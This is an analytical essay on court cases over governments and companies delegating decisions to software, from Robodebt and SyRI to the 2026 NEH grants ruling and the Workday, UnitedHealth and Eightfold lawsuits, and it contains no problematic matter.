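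By August 2015 the agency had accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. Auditors later reviewed over 22,000 of the findings and judged 93% of them wrong. Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against agencies, had been rejecting such findings since at least 2014, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The agency stopped the automated findings in 2015, under pressure from a federal class action, the federal government and the press. In 2017 it settled the class action by promising human review of every fraud allegation, and the legislature passed a law requiring human involvement.

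Compensation took longer. A class action against the agency ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement, nine years after the automated findings stopped. Two of the contractors behind MiDAS paid a total of $180,000, and an appeals court dismissed the claims against individual officials in that case. In 2025 claimants were still alleging in court that the agency had broken its 2017 promise.

Australia made a similar arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. From 2016, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with a fortnightly average of their annual income from tax records. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the thirteen in which they had correctly reported earning nothing.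 The agency treated the difference as a debt unless the person could find old payslips to disprove it.

From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled in individual cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those decisions and the government did not appeal them, so the scheme continued. A campaign called #NotMyDebt collected people's stories, and the Senate held inquiries. Early in 2019, Victoria Legal Aid sued in the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, but the agency withdrew her debt before a judge could rule on the scheme. The lawyers then brought a case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019, the government conceded that case, and the court declared by consent that averaged income alone could not support the demand for payment.

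The scheme collapsed soon after that. In 2020 the government promised to refund about A$721 million, and it later settled a class action. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, reported in 2023 that Robodebt had been neither fair nor legal. The court case took only months once the lawyers had a claimant whose debt the agency could not cancel because it had already seized her tax refund.

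Gilman argues that individual hearings cannot deal with errors on this scale. The experience of Michigan and Australia supports this, since officials in both places lost case after case and kept using the software. Cases that challenged the whole method achieved more, but they needed lawyers who could see a pattern across many clients.

### SyRI and TennCare Connect

Dutch campaigners challenged the law behind System Risk Indication (SyRI) instead of waiting for the system to harm a particular client. SyRI let authorities combine records on tax, benefits, work, housing and debts to pick out people who might be committing fraud, and they used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A group of civil rights organisations sued in 2018, and the country's largest trade union joined them. A publicity campaign ran alongside the case, and the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty sent the court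 a brief supporting the challenge.

The District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, so neither the judges nor the people flagged could check whether the system worked fairly. The court did not decide whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under EU data protection law. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended about two years after the suit began.

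The ruling did not cover other Dutch systems. Gilman recounts that the tax authority had wrongly accused as many as 30,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a separate algorithm, and that the affair reached a crisis only with a parliamentary investigation and the government's resignation in January 2021. In 2024 the Dutch parliament finished passing a law on data-sharing between authorities, which opponents had nicknamed “Super SyRI”.

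In 2019 Tennessee introduced TennCare Connect, a system built by the consultancy Deloitte that decides who qualifies for Medicaid. In *A.M.C. v. Smith*, which began in March 2020, people who had lost coverage claimed that the software loaded wrong information about households and did not consider all the categories under which they might qualify. After a trial, a federal judge found in August 2024 that the state had violated the Medicaid statute, due process and disability law. He wrote that eligible people should not need “luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering” to get coverage.

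That took more than four years. For much of that time, a pandemic emergency rule barred states from ending most people's coverage, which probably protected claimants more than the lawsuit did. The court condemned how the state had run the system but did not forbid it to use software to decide eligibility.

### Loomis and police facial recognition

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a more direct objection to delegating judgment to software. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. When the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, she mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because the company kept its method secret, and that the score described groups of people instead of him.

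The court ruled against him, holding that a judge may consider such a score as long as it does not determine the sentence, and noting that the sentencing judge had other reasons for his decision. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, for example that the method was proprietary and that some studies had raised questions about how the tool classified minority offenders. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The wording of *Loomis* protects human judgment more explicitly than the benefit cases do, but a judge can satisfy it by stating that the score was one factor among several, and an appeal court has little means of checking whether that was true.

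English courts first ruled against police use of live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a police watchlist, and later upheld it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. Police bodies then wrote more detailed guidance. In 2026 the Divisional Court upheld police use of the technology because clear safeguards and requirements of proportionality governed it, according to the New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026). The 2020 judgment had set out what a lawful system would need, and by 2026 such a system was easier to defend. The litigation produced the rules that some campaigners wanted, but not the removal of the cameras that others sought.

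### What judges rule on

Most successful claimants proved that an agency had given no notice, withheld its reasons or made calculation errors. An agency can correct all of these problems and still let software decide. Arkansas made its algorithm lawful again by describing it to the public, and Idaho could satisfy its settlement with a better tool. The National Health Law Program's *Fairness in Automated Decision-Making Systems* similarly argues that people should be able to find out that a system was used, identify its errors and have them corrected. That would protect claimants from wrong decisions, but an agency could meet these demands with an accurate system and clear letters, even if it had no experienced caseworkers left.

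American courts have disagreed about whether agencies must tell people about the software. Brown and colleagues report that courts in Idaho and West Virginia accepted notices that explained a budget without mentioning the tool that had calculated it. The Arkansas federal court did require a reference to the algorithm. The West Virginia court also welcomed a chance for people to report errors to the state before appealing, which brings human review back into the process, but only for those who notice a mistake.

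Judges rarely ask whether the official should have delegated the decision at all. The legal doctrine limiting subdelegation addresses that question, but the benefit cases rested on other claims. Michigan came closest to restoring human decisions, through a settlement and a statute. In the opening example, a claimant who lost money could probably sue the benefits office over an unexplained letter, but the office's decision to stop replacing caseworkers would be much harder to challenge because nobody could show a personal loss. In *Brandy C. v. Palmer* (2018), which Brown and colleagues summarise, a federal court rejected a disability discrimination claim against Florida's new budget algorithm because none of the plaintiffs had yet lost benefits.

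The quickest results came where a government gave in, as in Australia, or where organisations could challenge a law directly, as in the Netherlands. Elsewhere claimants waited years, and Brown and colleagues conclude that relief is almost always delayed and can be temporary. Publicity or politicians contributed to the outcomes in Arkansas, Michigan and Australia. Idaho and Tennessee are better evidence that a court can act on its own, because these influences mattered less to the rulings there, although Idaho's legislature still controlled the money afterwards.

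State immunity makes waiting riskier. Elder Law Answers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* reports that in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a Nebraskan's claim that an inadequate notice had ended her Medicaid coverage, because she had not alleged a continuing violation. Bessey's lawyers have instead asked for an order that Nebraska stop using its assessment process until it meets the law's requirements.

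## Legal rules against officials handing their discretion to software

Some older rules of public law concern who makes a decision, unlike most of the claims in the benefit cases. If a statute gives a power to a particular official and a model in practice exercises it, a court could find the result unlawful even if the model is accurate and the decision letter is clear. Lawyers call it subdelegation when an official passes on such a power. Judges developed the rules against it for ministers, committees and private associations, and have only begun to consider how those rules apply to software.

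### Delegation and fettering in English law

When Parliament gives an official a power, the official may not delegate it unless the statute allows it. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers, Lord Sales (2025) explains that improper delegation lets the decision-maker Parliament chose escape responsibility and accountability. His views carry weight because he is a justice of the UK Supreme Court, but the lecture is not legally binding.

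In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), an English court applied the rule to a council that had licensed a cinema on condition that it showed no film without a certificate from the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. The court held that the council had handed its own power to the board. In *Mills v London County Council* (1925), the court accepted a similar condition because the council had kept the right to make exceptions. A benefits office that refused every claim above a vendor's risk score would be in much the same position as the council in *Ellis*. If the office added a sentence to its manual allowing caseworkers to make exceptions, it could rely on *Mills*, even if caseworkers rarely made any.

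In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that officials may act in a minister's name, because ministers could not do their jobs if they had to make every decision in person. The law treats the official's decision as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. The principle does not apply when the law requires the minister to decide personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a more junior minister had made the detention order without the secretary of state's personal consideration.

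Sales warns public bodies not to assume that the *Carltona* principle covers software, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person allows delegation to a machine. Part of the principle's rationale applies to software, since a minister can answer to Parliament for a program as well as for a clerk. But the judges in *Carltona* also expected ministers to choose officials senior enough for the work, and programs have no obvious equivalent of seniority.

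An official with discretion must also be willing to use it. Lawyers say that an official "fetters" a discretion by following a policy so rigidly that no individual case could change the result. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the ministry refused a company grants towards gas cylinders that cost about £20 each because it gave no grants for items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a department may follow a rule as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

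Software that weighs the same inputs for everyone cannot take account of a fact its designers left out. Sales therefore suggests that using such software for discretionary decisions may be unlawful unless the person who holds the power oversees it. That person might have to use it only as an aid, for example to pick out cases for closer attention. Sales thinks that officials who rely on software could defend their decisions by showing that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. He also notes that courts increasingly value consistency, which software can improve.

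The fettering argument will probably weaken as models get better. Sales describes automated systems as applying rigid criteria, which is true of a scoring formula but less so of a language model that can read a claimant's letter and respond to an argument nobody anticipated. The rule against delegation applies however flexible the model is. An official may take advice from anyone, including, presumably, a model that drafts a decision. But in *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the court quashed a refusal of permission to dig for gravel because the housing minister had deferred to the agriculture minister's objection. An official who signs whatever the model drafts is open to the same challenge, if the claimant can prove that the official did so.

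### Pintarich and the missing mental process

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a legal test that required human thought worked against the citizen. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. An official discussed the request with both men, then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced and sent a letter that the official had not read. In it, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which it said included interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only part of the interest.

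Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again. Two of the three appeal judges thought he had read the letter in the natural way but ruled against him. In their view, a decision to waive interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano, who wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so large a sum, had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay his tax. Since nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, there had been no decision to waive it.

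The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to be common. They refused to let Pintarich argue, so late in the case, that the letter had created a contract or a promise the office had to keep. He also had to pay the office's legal costs.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official had acted within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest, was handling the request and had deliberately produced the letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He wrote that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional", and that the legal concept of a decision could not stay the same while technology changed how agencies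 decide.

Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity and argued that people will trust government less if officials can disown computer-generated letters.

Only the agency knows what its staff were thinking, so it can use the majority's test much more easily than a citizen can, even though the test seems to protect human judgment. Suppose a benefits office stopped someone's payments without any human thought. The claimant could cite *Pintarich* to argue that the office had decided nothing and must go on paying. The office could reply that, without a decision, the claimant had nothing to appeal against. Kerr's approach would be better for most claimants because, although they could not rely on the absence of human thought, they could hold the office to its letters and challenge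 them on ordinary grounds such as fettering.

A legislature can also remove this legal obstacle by authorizing an agency to automate decisions. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions in Australian law that let computers make decisions on an official's behalf. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the secretary of state's benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. A claimant would therefore struggle to argue that the department had no power to automate a decision covered by that act.

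### Delegation and reasons in American law

American courts give agencies more freedom to delegate decisions to their own staff than to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington presumed that an agency may delegate to its subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise. It refused to extend that presumption to outsiders, who may pursue different goals and make it harder for the public to know whom to blame. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had let state commissions decide which parts of their networks telephone companies had to share with competitors, and the court struck this down. It said that an agency may seek outside advice but may not use that as a pretext for rubber-stamping someone else's decision.

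A model that an agency runs and configures itself looks more like equipment than like an outside party given the agency's discretion. The objection to delegation is stronger if a vendor sets the thresholds, updates the model and keeps the method secret, because the vendor's staff are then making choices that Congress left to the agency. A court could review those choices without deciding whether a program can hold power.

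The private nondelegation doctrine is a constitutional limit on giving government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. The Court was concerned that these groups would regulate competitors whose interests conflicted with their own. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it let private boards propose coal prices because a public agency had the power to approve or change them.

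In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. A private company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set how much telecommunications companies pay in. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the estimate takes effect as if approved. A federal appeals court had found the arrangement unconstitutional, partly because the FCC seemed to accept the company's figures routinely. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that the company only advises the FCC, which makes the final decision.

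This makes it difficult to argue for a strict constitutional test of human review. The FCC's legal control over the figures was enough, even though it approved them readily. If an agency can approve figures by staying silent, it has a good argument that a caseworker can approve a model's recommendation with a click. But the case concerned the Constitution and a budget estimate governed by detailed rules. It did not overrule the 2004 decision, which interpreted a statute, so a claimant who objects that an official approved a recommendation without real review would do better to rely on the statute that gave the agency its power.

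American agencies must also give reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action as arbitrary if the agency did not examine the relevant data and explain its choice. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived. An agency that relies on a model may therefore have to explain why the model suits the task, and cannot substitute a better-sounding reason afterwards. Sales notes that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons under English law, though statutes or fairness often require them to.

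A duty to give reasons does not require a person to have thought of them. A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any result, and the explanation may have little to do with how the official or the model reached it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence. But in 1941, ruling on the same dispute, the Court said that judges should not normally question officials about their thought processes. A claimant may therefore have a right to a decision-maker who considers the evidence but no way to find out whether the official did so.

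### The 2026 humanities grants ruling

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and education. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders sued. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

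McMahon's opinion describes the process in unusual detail because the plaintiffs had obtained the evidence. The government first produced 27 documents and told the court they were the complete record. None showed that officials had used AI. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which yielded about 3,700 more documents, and the officials involved had to testify.

President Trump had ordered agencies in January 2025 to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 by how closely it related to DEI and similar subjects. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. Neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before.

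Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had considered unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT short grant descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

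ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and an anthology of Holocaust fiction by Soviet Jewish writers. It also answered yes for a library's project to digitise old books with movable flaps, which it described as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox copied such answers into the lists he used to choose which grants to cancel. According to SDNY Blog, which follows the court, McMahon found no "meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense".

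Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare grants if the explanation in the spreadsheet showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside NEH. Only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden survived.

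McMahon held that the government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the views it associated with them. She also found that officials had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using classifications such as race, sex and religion without a legitimate reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Finally, she held that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, because Congress had given power over NEH's funding to its chairperson. She called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf" for a decision that others had made.

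The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the grant cancellations, ordered it to rescind them and prohibited it from giving the money to anyone else. The order covers a class of grant holders as well as the people who sued. Earlier, she had declined to order the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) to pay out the grants because she thought only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government, could do so.

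The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, told grant holders that the government still had to comply in the meantime and urged them to apply for reinstatement by 13 July (ACLS 2026). On 5 August McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers won a share of it as fees. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August.

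### How much of the ruling depended on AI

McMahon held that DOGE's staff lacked authority because they had taken a decision that belonged to NEH's chairperson. McMahon did not prohibit officials from using AI to select grants for cancellation. Fox would have violated the First Amendment just as clearly if he had sorted the grants by hand to find views the administration disliked. He had already searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" before his first meeting with NEH's leaders.

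If the chairperson had instead used ChatGPT to find grants whose holders had missed reporting deadlines, and had cancelled them without checking, the free speech and equal protection claims would probably have disappeared, as would the objection that DOGE had taken over. The grant holders could still argue that the statute did not allow cancellation for missed deadlines, or that the chairperson had acted arbitrarily by not considering any grant individually. The arbitrariness claim comes closest to a complaint about unthinking delegation to software. McMahon did not decide that claim in the actual case, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear such claims about cancelled grants, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds.

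The judge also rejected the government's suggestion that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that she called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and said that it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. Under her reasoning, an agency that chooses a system has to answer for what it produces, which is closer to Kerr's dissent in *Pintarich* than to the majority's view. Other courts could apply this reasoning to a benefits office even in a case with no free speech issue, although a trial judge's opinion does not bind them.

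The "fig leaf" passage is compatible with *Consumers' Research*, where easy approval was enough, because the FCC could reject the private company's figures, while McDonald tried to save some grants and failed. Together, the cases suggest that American courts will look for an official with a real power to refuse. They give little support to a requirement that the official use that power carefully. Caseworkers in the benefits office of the opening example seldom overruled the score, but they could, so a court would probably find that they had kept their discretion.

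In July 2025, McMahon had dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about closed programmes and staff cuts at NEH, partly because they lacked legal standing to bring them. This limit on what plaintiffs can challenge matters for the slow loss of human judgment.

### Whether existing doctrine can adapt

In their influential paper *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that American agencies can use machine learning within existing law if they do so responsibly. They did not see this as handing power to a rival decision-maker, because people still choose the goal an algorithm pursues, which makes it more like a measuring instrument. They also argued that an algorithm has no business interests, so it does not pose the danger that worried the court in *Carter Coal*.

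The grants case exposes a weakness in this argument. Coglianese and Lehr had in mind systems whose designers must state a goal precisely enough to express it mathematically. Fox could get more than a thousand verdicts from a general-purpose chatbot without deciding what his main term meant. Another weakness is that the company selling a model has interests, even if the model has none.

Sales is cautiously optimistic that English judges can adapt familiar grounds of review, but he also lists many procedural obstacles. Judicial review usually proceeds on written evidence, without witnesses, and courts seldom order a public body to disclose documents. Claimants normally have at most three months to start a claim, which is very little time to work out how an opaque system reached its result. Judges also take cases one at a time, however many people a faulty system has affected.

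For most of these problems, he proposes remedies that would not need new legislation. Courts could extend deadlines, hear from technical experts and group similar cases together. They could also require a public body to explain its system before a claim begins, and expect it to account for the system's results where there are signs of a wider fault. But he is wary of letting judges strike down a whole scheme because it creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness, an approach the Supreme Court rejected in 2021. He would also avoid orders that force an agency to scrap an expensive and generally effective system.

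The Law Commission of England and Wales, which officially recommends changes to the law, was less hopeful in 2025, saying that judicial review is not well suited to automated decisions. Sales concedes much of this. He calls judicial review an incomplete answer and says Parliament is best placed to guide officials on when automation is inappropriate. He and the Commission disagree mainly about how much judges can fix in the meantime. Judges' case-by-case method should work tolerably well where a claimant has lost something and can get the agency's documents. But it is a poor way to decide in advance which powers an official must exercise in person, because a judge can rule only after someone has suffered a loss and sued.

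A statute could settle that question for many agencies at once. The Law Commission has taken on a review of automated decision-making in the public sector, and New Zealand has its own law reform review. Neither appears to have led to legislation yet. Until one does, judges will have to apply existing statutes, whose drafters, as Sales observes, very often gave no thought to automated decisions.

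## Lawsuits against companies that let software decide about people

The rules against subdelegation bind officials because a legislature gave them their powers. A private company has no duty to decide for itself and may generally leave a decision to a clerk, a contractor or a program. Someone turned down by a company's software must therefore point to another legal wrong. Discrimination law forbids practices that put certain groups at an unjustified disadvantage. Contract law applies if the company promised to decide in a particular way, and an insurer also owes its customers good faith. Consumer protection statutes can require a company to disclose the information it holds about people and let them correct it.

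American courts seldom use negligence law to compensate people for purely financial losses, even when a company has carelessly delegated a decision to software. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) describes a negligence suit that a federal court allowed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but that case concerned a teenager's suicide rather than a financial loss. People who have lost a job interview or a few weeks of insured care usually rely on other laws. Three American lawsuits are testing how far those laws reach, and no court has yet decided whether any of the defendants broke them.

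### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

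Employers use Workday's platform to collect and sort applications. One optional feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Because Workday was not the employer, Mobley argued that it had acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found this plausible enough for the case to continue. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. To win, Mobley must identify a specific practice and show that it significantly disadvantaged a protected group.

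Lin based Workday's possible liability on delegation. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers "delegate traditional hiring functions" to its tools, and Lin reasoned that software that recommends some applicants and rejects others takes part in the decision. If the software only applied the employer's criteria, it would be no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable as an agent. Lin relied on the same distinction in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. She held that the software did not have to reject applicants automatically, and that an applicant might qualify to join if the employer had only received a "low" rating.

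Workday told the court that its customers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications since September 2020, and that a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. More than 15,000 have joined the case so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

Lin has since widened the case. In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts have ruled that they cannot (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed claims under California law even for applicants outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which Workday says would include millions of applicants.

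Workday opposed the classes in November and asked Lin to break up the existing age group. It argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and configure the software differently, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. These reports cannot show whether the software changed anyone's chances, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected. The same pattern among applicants generally would be a serious problem for the plaintiffs. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

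### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In November 2023 patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the public health insurance for older Americans. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth stopped paying for care based on estimates from nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

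Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrode the state laws behind them. He let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without ruling on what Medicare should cover. Of the three lawsuits, this one comes closest to challenging the practice of letting software decide, because if software made the decision, UnitedHealth may have broken its contract even where the software's estimate was medically sound.

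In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge refused UnitedHealth's request that the plaintiffs first examine only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' own cases. UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs documents about the tool's purpose, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. It must also disclose the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, staff incentives, and its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. It can withhold the source code, data and rules, because the judge did not think they mattered to a claim about a broken promise. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

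The court has not settled how many patients the case covers. UnitedHealth said that thousands of current and former employees were involved in ending coverage for members of the proposed class, so the class is probably large. No judge had certified the class by May 2026, when the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for certification.

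By August the two sides were arguing about damages. The plaintiffs want to recover a "price premium", the amount by which members overpaid for their insurance because of UnitedHealth's alleged misconduct, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). If a court accepted this, members could recover money for not getting the human decision they were promised, separate from the cost of any care that UnitedHealth wrongly refused. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

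### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the company's software ranks job candidates for employers such as Microsoft and Chevron, using data it allegedly collects from social media and other online sources. The plaintiffs say the software labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer reads their applications.

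The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's "Match Score" should be treated like a credit report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports on a person's character and reputation as well as on debts. If the score is such a report, applicants should have been told about it and given a chance to correct mistakes. The plaintiffs would not have to prove that the software discriminated or that they lost a job because of it.

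The act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for a wilful violation, so a class of one million applicants could claim at least $100 million from Eightfold. The plaintiffs allege that the company collected data on more than a billion workers. Many of those workers may never have applied to one of its customers, however, and no court has certified a class.

In April 2026 Eightfold asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the lawsuit as a test of the plaintiffs' theory. If the plaintiffs win, applicants will be able to see and dispute what Eightfold holds about them, but an employer could still reject them based on the corrected score.

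### How liability puts a price on delegation

The best argument for these lawsuits is economic. A company that replaces human reviewers with software keeps the savings, while the people it wrongly turns down suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. Damages make the company pay for that harm. They can also influence companies that haven't been sued, since any firm with similar software has to consider that it could be sued too.

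Suppose a screening tool saves an employer $2 million a year, but its lawyers see a 5% chance each year of a $50 million judgment. The expected cost of lawsuits is $2.5 million a year, more than the tool saves. If paying recruiters $1 million a year to read doubtful applications reduced the chance to 1%, the expected cost would fall by $2 million, twice what the recruiters are paid. The employer would then have a financial reason to restore some human judgment, without any new law or public campaign.

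Private lawsuits can also continue when the government changes its position. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator for workplace discrimination, supported Mobley early in his case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. Three weeks later, Lin let thousands of applicants join Mobley's age claim.

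Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, is expensive and can expose what managers hoped the software would do. Company employees, unlike American officials, are not normally shielded from questions about how they reached a decision, so the plaintiffs can ask UnitedHealth's medical directors about theirs.

News of the UnitedHealth order spread quickly among insurers' advisers. Polster and Lentini (2026) drew lessons from it within six weeks in *Insurer Lessons From 1st Wave Of GenAI Coverage Rulings*, and Chipman and Graham (2026) published their own that July in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. These articles show that the warning reached other companies' lawyers, but they don't show that any insurer changed how it decides claims.

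How much a company could lose depends largely on whether a court certifies a class. Few lawyers would take a case over one lost interview, but a million such claims can threaten even a large company. Software can make claims easier to group because it may have treated everyone in the same way. Lin accepted that reasoning in 2025, when the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations. They now need evidence, including a way to show whose applications the AI scored. Patients suing another UnitedHealth unit over HIV prevention coverage had a similar problem. In March 2026, a judge in the same Minnesota court refused to certify their class because they had no reliable way to identify its members, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026).

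Liability insurers could pass the cost of lawsuits on to businesses that never read court rulings. An insurer might charge more to an employer that could not explain who checks its software's recommendations. But if the insurer charged every client the same, employers would gain nothing by being careful. If it refused to cover AI claims, a wealthy company would have a strong reason to be careful, but a small one might risk bankruptcy instead.

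Contracts between vendors and their customers determine who ultimately pays. An employer can ask a vendor to test its software and cover any damages, and the vendor can raise its price or refuse. Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet also gives vendors a reason to leave more of the settings to their customers. In *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, Strydom (2026) advises employers to be able to show which AI features they turned on and why. That would make someone at each company consider what to delegate to the software when setting it up, but not when rejecting an applicant.

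These contracts can also make a case harder to prove. Workday's customers prohibit it from looking at applicants' personal data unless a court orders it to. In 2025 Lin thought this exception would probably give the plaintiffs what they needed to notify people. But Strydom reports that the court later refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data, because it belongs to the employers. Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age at all, since the data they obtained did not include it.

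### Why companies may pay and still delegate

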